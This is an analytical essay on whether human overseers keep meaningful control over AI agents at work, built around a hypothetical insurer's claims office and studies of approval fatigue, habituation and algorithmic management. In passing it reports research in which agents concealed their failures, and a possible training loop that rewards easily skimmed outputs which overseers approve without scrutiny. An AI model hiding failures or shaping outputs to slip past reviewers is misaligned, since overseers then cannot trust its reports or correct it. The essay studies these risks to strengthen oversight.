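# Human-machine workforces and the loss of meaningful human control

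## What a hybrid workforce is and what controlling it means

A hybrid workforce consists of people and automated systems that share the work of one organisation. They may work side by side, as when a hospital's software and its radiologists read the same scans, or the system may direct or equip the worker, as when a warehouse system sends a picker to the next shelf. Many of the newer systems are AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as databases and email to carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. As these systems do more of the work, the remaining staff increasingly act as overseers, people assigned to watch the systems, approve or correct their work, or stop them.

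People supervised automated systems before AI agents existed. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". AI agents have brought this arrangement into ordinary office work, where one person may answer for thousands of decisions about other people's money or health. Someone can hold this job without controlling the decisions.

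### A claims office before and after

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's claims office runs 40 AI agents. Each agent reads a claim, looks up the policy, compares the customer's photographs with the repair estimate, and then pays, refuses or asks for more documents. The agents make 1,000 decisions an hour in total, and five human overseers are answerable for them. If the overseers shared the decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 18 seconds per decision. Before automation, the office employed several dozen claims handlers, supervised by team leaders. Five questions help show how the automated office differs from the earlier one: who sets the goals, who decides each case, who can stop or override a decision, who can see what happened, and who is answerable.

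The insurer's managers set the goals in both offices. In the old office, handlers learned the goals through training, memos and arguments at team meetings, and a handler who thought a rule too harsh could apply it leniently. In the new office, the managers and the vendor's engineers write the goals into the agents' instructions and thresholds. A target such as closing 90% of claims within a day takes effect across all 40 agents at once, with nobody in between to apply it more leniently. The agents also decide every case except the few they refer to a person.

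Stopping a decision also works differently. Before, any handler could refuse to sign and a team leader could call back any file, so each of dozens of people could stop some decisions. Now five overseers can override an agent by replacing its decision with another, provided they look at the claim in time. They may also have a switch that halts all 40 agents. No team leader had that much power, but using the switch also stops every sound payment, so the overseers have good reason to hesitate.

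The automated office may well keep a better record of what happened. A handler's file held a few notes and the handler forgot the rest, whereas the agents can log every document they open and every step they take. But 1,000 decisions an hour produce more logs than five people can read, and a list of steps may not show why an agent refused a claim.

On paper, answerability has changed least. The insurer answers to the customer in both offices, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. But the person who answers for decisions inside the firm used to be a handler who had read the files herself, and is now an overseer who never saw most of the decisions.

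An overseer in that position may have formal authority over a decision but lack the time, knowledge or power to change it. This is called nominal oversight. In *Beyond Symbolic Control*, Mitchell (2026) contrasts it with genuine oversight, in which people can understand and evaluate the system's outputs and have the institutional authority to override them. The distinction is useful, but Mitchell runs a company that develops autonomous systems with built-in governance, so his claim that nominal oversight is the main failure in deployed AI needs support from other sources.

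### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers have had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale of ten levels of automation, reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), is easy to apply to insurance.

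| Level | Division of work | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job and hands it to the computer to carry out | A handler decides; software issues the payment |
| 2 | The computer helps by setting out the options | The screen lists "pay", "refuse" and "ask for documents" |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person may ignore | The screen recommends "pay" |
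| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take | The handler sees a single proposed decision |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The payment waits for an overseer's click |
| 6 | The computer announces the action in time for the person to stop it | The payment leaves at five o'clock unless an overseer holds it |
| 7 | The computer does the job and then reports it | Overseers receive a list of the day's payments |
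| 8 | The computer reports only when someone asks | The list exists for anyone who opens it |
| 9 | The computer determines what the person hears about | Agents report only the claims they rate as unusual |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job and whether to report it | An agent reopens old claims unprompted and may tell nobody |

For the overseers, the most important division on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 a person is *in the loop*, which means she must approve each decision before it takes effect. At level 6 she is *on the loop*, which means the system acts and she may step in. If she does nothing because she is tired, busy or away, a payment is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. An insurer can mix the two, for instance by holding large payments for approval and letting small ones go through unless she stops them.

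Tsamados and colleagues also cite Sheridan's later account, in which a supervisor of machines plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors the computer's work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience. The old undersea operator might do all five. In the claims office, managers and the vendor plan and teach, while the overseers monitor and intervene. The overseers have to correct a system whose instructions they did not write, and what they learn from its mistakes never reaches the people who could change it unless someone asks them.

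The scale has well-known weaknesses. Nobody has produced proper guidance on how to choose a level for a given setting, and Sheridan himself conceded that the scale was a rudimentary aid to thinking, not a guideline. Critics cited by Tsamados and colleagues add that it lacks empirical validation and leaves out moral responsibility. It also assigns a single level to a whole job, even though a job has several parts.

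Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with that last problem by splitting a task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. In the claims office they look like this:

- Information acquisition: an agent collects the policy, the photographs and the repair invoice.
- Information analysis: it estimates the cost of the damage and the likelihood of fraud.
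- Decision and action selection: it chooses between paying, refusing and asking for more.
- Action implementation: it sends the money and the letter.

Suppose the insurer automates all of this except the choice to pay or refuse. People still decide every claim, and an organisation chart would show them in charge, but they base their decisions on a file and a fraud score that agents produced. If an agent failed to fetch the only photograph that showed the water damage, the overseer may refuse the claim in good conscience. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong or to miss what it did not flag, makes that outcome more likely. So it matters which functions people keep. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human work as well as removing tasks, and can add new demands for coordination.

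Tsamados and colleagues would go further and drop the idea of a supervisor above a machine. They argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents, need frequent human instruction in ordinary language during use, so control comes from people and machines working as a team. That seems right for an analyst who works all day with one assistant, but it is less clear what teaming would mean for five people and 40 agents.

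### Meaningful human control

Neither the levels nor the functions show whether the human's work has any real effect. An overseer who clicks "approve" 200 times an hour is at level 5, and so is one who studies each file. People now describe the difference as one of *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons.

In 2013 the British government was promising that weapons would always remain under human control. Its Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that only "a small technical step" separated a drone that reports targets from one that fires based on its own sensor data, and that the second could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, pointed out that the government could keep its promise with too little human control. Some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission,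 and that alone is clearly not enough. The paper asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

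Two years later, in a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), brought the idea to delegates to the Convention on Conventional Weapons.

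By then the phrase had many supporters but no agreed meaning. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it using work on free will. They drew on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone lies hurt in the street fails the first test, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed man fails the second. The paper applies both tests to whole systems of people, software and devices to derive two necessary conditions for control.

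The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and it must do so reliably enough that it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. For the claims office this means, roughly:

- If a storm tore off the roof, the agent treats the claim as storm damage; if the roof was rotten, it does not.
- If the insurer decides to waive deadlines for customers in hospital, the agent stops refusing their late claims.

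A run of correct answers does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. The classifier did well, but it would be likely to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognize that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. In the military example, programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith. Finding such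 a person matters partly because she can be blamed afterwards, but also because she could prevent the harm.

Either condition can hold in the claims office without the other. Suppose the agents treat claims fairly across every kind of damage and adjust when the evidence changes. The vendor's engineers know how the agents weigh evidence but consider the insurer responsible for the decisions. The five overseers accept that responsibility, but they inherited the system from a manager who has left, and no one at the insurer has the training or access to find out how it works. Tracking holds but tracing fails, so customers get good decisions but no one is well placed to notice if that changes.

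The reverse can also happen. A claims manager has the training and access to examine the agents, and she knows that customers will rightly blame her for wrongful refusals, so tracing holds. But the agents have learned from old files that claims with long, well-written letters usually succeeded, and they now give the letter more weight than the damage. When they refuse a customer with a ruined kitchen because his note is only two lines long, tracking fails in the same way as it did with the wolves.

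Suppose the manager discovers the flaw but keeps the system because the refusals save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. By their reasoning, the manager's system is now under meaningful human control, though the control is bad, because it tracks the reasons of the person who deploys it. They accept this, since they consider control necessary but far from sufficient for a system to be good. A system can therefore be under human control even when the wrong people control it.

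The two accounts can judge the same office differently. Article 36 calls for a human action behind every attack and holds that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need separate, timely thought. If a disputed insurance claim needs that kind of thought, an office with 1,000 decisions an hour and five overseers almost certainly fails, because each overseer has 18 seconds per decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to act close to the moment of decision, so the same office could pass if its system is well designed and people understand it. Their account is more flexible but vaguer. It leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how responsive the system must be to them, and they grant that the answers depend on the setting and on contested values. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that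 the term "meaningful human control" has spread well beyond weapons and finds current accounts of it ambiguous. The concept still seems a better standard for workplaces than having a human in the loop, because it covers the overseer's understanding as well as her place in the process.

### How far organisations have got by late 2026

Many organisations use AI, but an office like the invented one is probably still unusual. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. Across all American businesses, the figure was 22%. These figures cover any use of AI, from an insurer whose staff draft letters with a chatbot to one running 40 agents, so they don't show how many firms run agents.

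Evidence on delegation comes from individual users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared how people produce similar outputs in its chat and Cowork products and in Claude Code, a tool for longer agentic tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth between user and model, while the median Claude Code session with the same kind of output had one human prompt. Claude Code users therefore had far fewer points at which they could change course. However, the data cover only one company's customers and rely on that company's own classification, and a user who writes one prompt may still read the result carefully.

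Outsiders can see little of how firms handle the risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest companies by market value and found that 32% acknowledged none of 24 AI risks. They estimate that the share is 62% among the largest 1,000. A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, so these figures measure disclosure and are weak evidence of control inside the firm.

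People who study these workplaces disagree about who ends up with control. Some think a well-equipped overseer can keep it, while others think the job requires things people cannot reliably do. Critics of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, rate or discipline workers, argue that control passes to employers. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that control may end up with no one, as machines replace people step by step in the roles that gave them influence over their institutions. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a person can catch a machine's mistakes, whether the skills needed to take over survive, whether human review can keep pace with machine output, and whether institutions let an overseer say no. The rest is about people other than the overseer, specifically whether human work stays essential and what happens to those whose work is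 no longer needed.

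## Two views of the person who supervises machines

### The overseer as a manager

People who think supervision works believe that an overseer can control AI agents much as a manager controls a department, and that it matters little how many of the agents' decisions the overseer reads. The head of a claims department does not read most of the claims her staff settle, but nobody would say she has lost control of the department. She sets targets, takes the hardest cases, looks through a few files each week and steps in when something goes wrong.

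Research on supervisory control began in the 1960s to compare a person working with machines to a supervisor working with subordinates, as Tsamados and colleagues recount. In Sheridan's strict definition, the operator intermittently gives the computer a new subgoal and receives a report, and the computer senses and adjusts on its own in between. Intermittent attention is therefore part of the design, and an operator who followed every step would duplicate the computer's work.

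The most detailed evidence that people supervise agents this way comes from a company that sells them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but the user could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. That could simply mean that people stop watching. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

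Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner checks each action beforehand and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. The experienced user has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" and needs to be able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this advice because its product works faster without approvals, though the advice may still be sound.

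Managers also depend on their staff to bring them difficult cases, and Claude Code sometimes does this. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

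Data from the company's own staff provide some evidence that less intervention can go with better work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Earned trust should produce this pattern, but so would better models, whether or not anyone was paying attention. A model also judged which tasks succeeded.

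A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session, separate planning decisions, such as the choice of a goal or a method, from execution decisions, such as which commands to run, and attribute each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, which is roughly how a manager and her staff would divide the work.

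The people who knew the subject best also delegated the most. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical novice's prompt and about 12 in response to an expert's. Expertise here means command of the problem rather than programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. Novices reached "verified success", the study's term for success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for everyone rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for, which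 counts as evidence of success.

This suggests that an overseer in the claims office needs to understand insurance more than software. It also suggests that people who let an agent do more are not always giving up control, since those best placed to judge the work let the agent do the most.

Carrying these results over to the office raises two problems. First, software is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects that verifying an agent's output may take considerable effort in law, medicine or finance. The second problem seems more serious. The people in these studies choose their own tasks and direct their own agent, while in the claims office, managers and the vendor do the planning and the five overseers watch the output. The people behind the 70% figure are therefore more like the insurer's managers than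 the overseers.

Tsamados and colleagues, who prefer teamwork to supervision, also think people can keep control. They object that supervision offers only what they call *negative control*, in which a person corrects the system after something goes wrong. They want *positive control* as well, in which the person helps shape the system's behaviour throughout. An overseer with only negative control can cancel a wrongful refusal of a flood claim, while one who also has positive control can work through a disputed claim with the agent, asking which exclusions it considered and having it get a second repair estimate before anyone decides.

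Tsamados and colleagues set four requirements for this kind of joint control:

- Both need a shared picture of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- They need a way to tell each other about uncertainty, malfunctions and changes of plan.
- Each must be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it stands out.
- They need conventions, which usually develop through repeated work together.

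The paper concedes that the shared picture is probably the hardest of these to achieve, because people cannot easily interpret or predict what the models do. It also cites a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, which found that most took place in laboratories and used simulations and computer games. Joint control is a plausible goal, but there is little evidence yet that it works in an office.

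### The overseer as a formality

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic case against relying on supervision, is older than any of these systems. It considers chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. She described a series of problems, each of which makes the next one worse.

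It begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are an arbitrary collection, tend to be difficult, and often come with little support. In the claims office, the agents would settle the claims for cracked windscreens, and the overseers would get the suspicious fires and the policies that lapsed a day before the accident.

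The operator's skills also fade. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may be inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and learn what works by trying it. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The mechanism is clear enough, but how much skill people actually lose has to be measured.

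The operator also loses track of what is happening. Someone who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state and what it is likely to do next. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A person who only responds to alarms has to start without that picture.

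Even if an operator who only monitors needs neither skill nor a mental picture of the process, Bainbridge argues that people are bad at monitoring too. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

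Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task because of a deeper difficulty. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, and now asks a person to check them. She cannot repeat the computer's reasoning at its speed, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgement should determine whether the results are acceptable.

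These problems combine when the machine fails. The situation is unusual, so operators need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but they have lost skill and suddenly have a great deal to do. Until then, the job is boring but carries heavy responsibility, which Bainbridge considered one of the worst combinations. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

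Some steps apply less well to AI agents in an office. An overseer who doubts a refusal can usually hold the claim and take an afternoon to review it, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. The argument about monitoring applies better, and may even be stronger, because a chemical plant has gauges that show when the temperature is wrong, but no alarm sounds when an agent refuses a valid claim in a polite, well-reasoned letter.

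Bainbridge proposed ways to make supervision more workable. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impractical. She wanted systems that fail obviously, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace people can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Where a failure would be too fast for any person, the response should be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her remedies cost money, and she pointed out that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. An insurer that bought agents to save on staff may be reluctant to pay for this.

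Organisations may also draw the opposite lesson from an operator's failures. Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people lose awareness and intervene badly, and their employer responds with more automation. One of their examples is the American Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. After an investigation, the US Army acknowledged that it lacked training standards, that its procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air.

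Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and used the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person is held responsible for what an automated system did, despite having limited control over it. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *This morning’s Observer column*, a blog post about the idea, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car. Tsamados and colleagues write that the operators in the first two cases could neither assess why their systems had failed nor understand how to correct the problem.

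The same could easily happen in the claims office. Suppose the agents refuse 300 valid storm claims over a weekend, and the log shows that an overseer approved each refusal. A regulator who reads the log finds a named person who approved them. Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires a person who was in a position to understand the system, and the overseer had 18 seconds per claim. The log can still look like tracing because each decision leads back to a human being. Elish's concept helps explain why a firm might keep an overseer with too little control to protect its customers, since she still protects the firm from blame.

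The central claim of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the job wears down the attention, judgement and skill it requires. (This is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, not the author of *Beyond Symbolic Control*.) Much of this follows Bainbridge, but the paper adds several points specific to AI agents.

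*Approval fatigue* occurs when people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A plant operator had only the plant to watch, but someone using an agent is usually trying to do her own work too, and each request interrupts it. To judge a request properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, tool use and previous actions, and the agent generates this information faster than she can read it.

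Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this to mean that many people click through by reflex. In a test Anthropic ran with paid participants, people became worse at stopping dangerous commands as requests piled up. But the company had a reason to show that people do this badly, because the post announces that from August 2026 an automated check replaces most of these requests by default on several of the company's plans. Approving 97% could also be about right if nearly all the requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem willing to say no when the question is worth their time.

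Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's machines could not have had. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human reactions, such as whether users approve of the result. A tired overseer approves quickly, especially if the explanation is fluent. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of training data gets worse. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in any deployed agent. Some of their other evidence is also fairly thin, such as developers' own accounts of how dull the work has become.

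Like Bainbridge, they think the job can be improved. Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Remedy | What it involves | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer has to think before she can approve | She writes down "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The organisation saves human attention for decisions that need it | Agents settle windscreens alone; one overseer gets all the claims from the same storm together |
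| Behavioural monitoring | Managers track review times and overrides, and plant known errors | A fictitious claim with a clear fault appears in the queue |
| Training and exercises | Overseers keep doing the underlying work without AI | Each settles some claims by hand every week |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks | After an hour of approvals, an overseer moves to calling customers |
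| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise and no incentive to approve | Bonuses do not depend on the number of claims closed |

Most of these would slow the office down. An overseer who forms her own view of a claim before seeing the agent's has to read the claim, which is impossible in 18 seconds. The insurer would have to either hire more people or send each person far fewer decisions and accept that nobody checks the rest beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, employers could use the data to rate them, and people may dislike systems that discourage them from relying on AI.

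### Earned trust or fading attention?

Defenders of supervision can reply that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and that the studies of fatigue may describe a transitional period. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often as part of a long plan that is already under way. Some people expect better explanations to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that explanations help only if someone reads them critically, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust.

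The manager comparison is also weak here. A manager who reads few files relies on her staff to report problems, and she has many staff members, with different habits and their own reasons to speak up. The 40 agents share the same instructions and may share the same blind spot. Tsamados and colleagues say that current models are poor at recognising and communicating what they cannot do, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures. Claude Code's questions are a good sign, but they cover only the problems it detects.

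Sceptics can also reasonably argue that the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% shows that experienced users are still present and active, but not that they catch more errors. When Anthropic classified the reasons people interrupted, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore not made to catch a mistake. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

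Approval rates have a similar problem, because they can rise either when the agents improve or when the overseer misses more errors. Suppose an overseer in the claims office reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. She stops 80 of the wrong ones and approves the other 920 decisions. A year later, she approves 960 out of 1,000. The agents may have improved, so that only 50 decisions were wrong and she stopped 40 of them. Or the agents may be no better, and she stopped only 40 of 100 wrong decisions. In the first case, 10 wrong decisions reach customers, and in the second, 60 do. Nobody can tell from the approval rate which has happened without knowing how many decisions were wrong.

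This is the main difficulty with the best attempt so far to separate the two explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Across ten steps of growing experience, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues more than longer reading.

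Submissions did not get smaller over the period, so size does not explain the rise in approval of the agents' code. General leniency does not explain it either, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against the idea that approval rose only because the agents improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

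Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits better than earned trust, because a reviewer whose trust had grown would approve more but inspect just as carefully. This is unconvincing, because a manager who has learned that an employee does good work reads less of it, and that is much of the point of trusting someone. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. They acknowledge that some reduction in effort may be rational and that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

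Data on where an overseer directs her attention could help. If her trust is earned, she should take longer over a large or unusual claim than over a windscreen claim. The warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for are review times that don't grow with the complexity of the work and reviewers who stop asking for more information when a decision matters more. One of Anthropic's own figures is slightly worrying. Among the agents that other companies build on its models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither shows that anyone was watching the most important parts of the work.

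Planted errors would give a more direct answer, because the organisation knows how many there are and can compare how many an overseer catches in her first month and her twelfth. Bainbridge doubted a related idea, warning that operators would stop trusting the computer if engineers made it fail more often to keep them alert. A fictitious claim that never reaches a customer does less damage than a real failure, but overseers may learn to spot the fakes and relax about everything else.

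The insurer could also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved decisions, with enough time and the full file. In the example above, a sample of 200 would include about two wrong decisions if the agents had improved, and about 12 if the overseer's attention had faded. That difference is large enough to notice, provided the insurer still employs someone who can recognise a wrong decision.

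## The view that control passes from workers to employers

Each overseer in the claims office has 18 seconds per decision because the insurer employs only five overseers. With 50, each would have three minutes. Researchers in a long tradition of studying work start from facts like this and argue that automation moves control from the people who do the work to the people who buy and configure the system. They also argue that studying only the overseer and the machine leaves out the employer, who decides the most.

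### Who plans the work and who learns from it

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the classic version of the argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He based it on the writings of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch. Taylor complained that skilled machinists knew more about their trade than their managers did, so the machinists could decide how fast a job should go. He wanted managers to collect that knowledge and turn it into rules, move all planning into an office, and then tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

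A worker who only carries out instructions finds it hard to argue with them, because only the planners know the reasons for them. She also costs less to employ, since the employer no longer pays for a whole trade when the job needs only a small part of it. Braverman's examples include machine tools that run from a programme. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose the cuts and guide the tool. With the new tools, a programmer in an office put those choices on a tape, and the person at the machine mostly loaded metal and watched. Braverman stressed that nothing in the technology required this, because a machinist could have learned to prepare the tape.

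The claims office fits this account well. Its former handlers knew which garages padded their invoices and which customers exaggerated their losses. Once the vendor has put that knowledge into the agents' thresholds, the insurer can use it without the handlers.

Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces including paper mills and insurance offices, thought the outcome was less fixed. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) she distinguished *automating* work, which means having a machine do what a person did, from *informating* it, which means using the machine's data to make the work visible. Mill operators who had judged pulp by its feel moved to control rooms full of readings. If the company taught them to interpret the readings and let them act on them, they could understand the mill better than before. But managers were often reluctant to share the data, since their authority depended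 partly on knowing more than their staff. The same data also let managers watch the operators more closely.

The insurer faces Zuboff's choice when it decides who can use the claims agents' logs. Overseers who could search the logs and change a bad threshold would know more about the office's claims than any handler did. If only managers could read the logs, they would serve mostly to measure how quickly each overseer clicks.

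### Six mechanisms of control

Algorithmic management gives employers tools for this kind of control that Taylor lacked. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on the subject, groups its findings into six mechanisms. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Two later investigations together provide an example of each mechanism. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) is a report on Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.

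- **Restricting:** A bank's loan-approval system gives staff few ways to record that a customer's bankruptcy followed a natural disaster.
- **Recommending:** A recruiting director's team starts from the AI's recommendation, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why.
- **Recording:** A timer at an Amazon workstation counts the seconds since the worker last scanned an item.
- **Rating:** A kiosk in the warehouse shows workers their speed and how they rank against their colleagues.
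- **Replacing:** Amazon can discipline the slowest workers, and dismisses those who receive repeated discipline.
- **Rewarding:** Workstation games let faster workers advance further, and some warehouses have held contests for snack vouchers.

A human foreman could do all six, but he had to sleep, and his workers could plead with him. Software can apply the same setting to every worker all day, and the person who chose the setting may never meet them. Kellogg and colleagues list manipulation, surveillance, precarity and stress among the effects on workers. They also call control "contested terrain", a phrase from Edwards, an earlier theorist of work, because workers resist it. Critics of Braverman often complained that he had left out this resistance.

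### How common the tools are

The best figures on adoption come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, including setting schedules, tracking location and penalising poor performance.

| | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
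|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are the shares of managers whose firms have at least one such tool. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. But the definition is broad enough to include software that only collects data about workers, without using AI, so an electronic timesheet could count. The survey also asked managers, not the people they manage.

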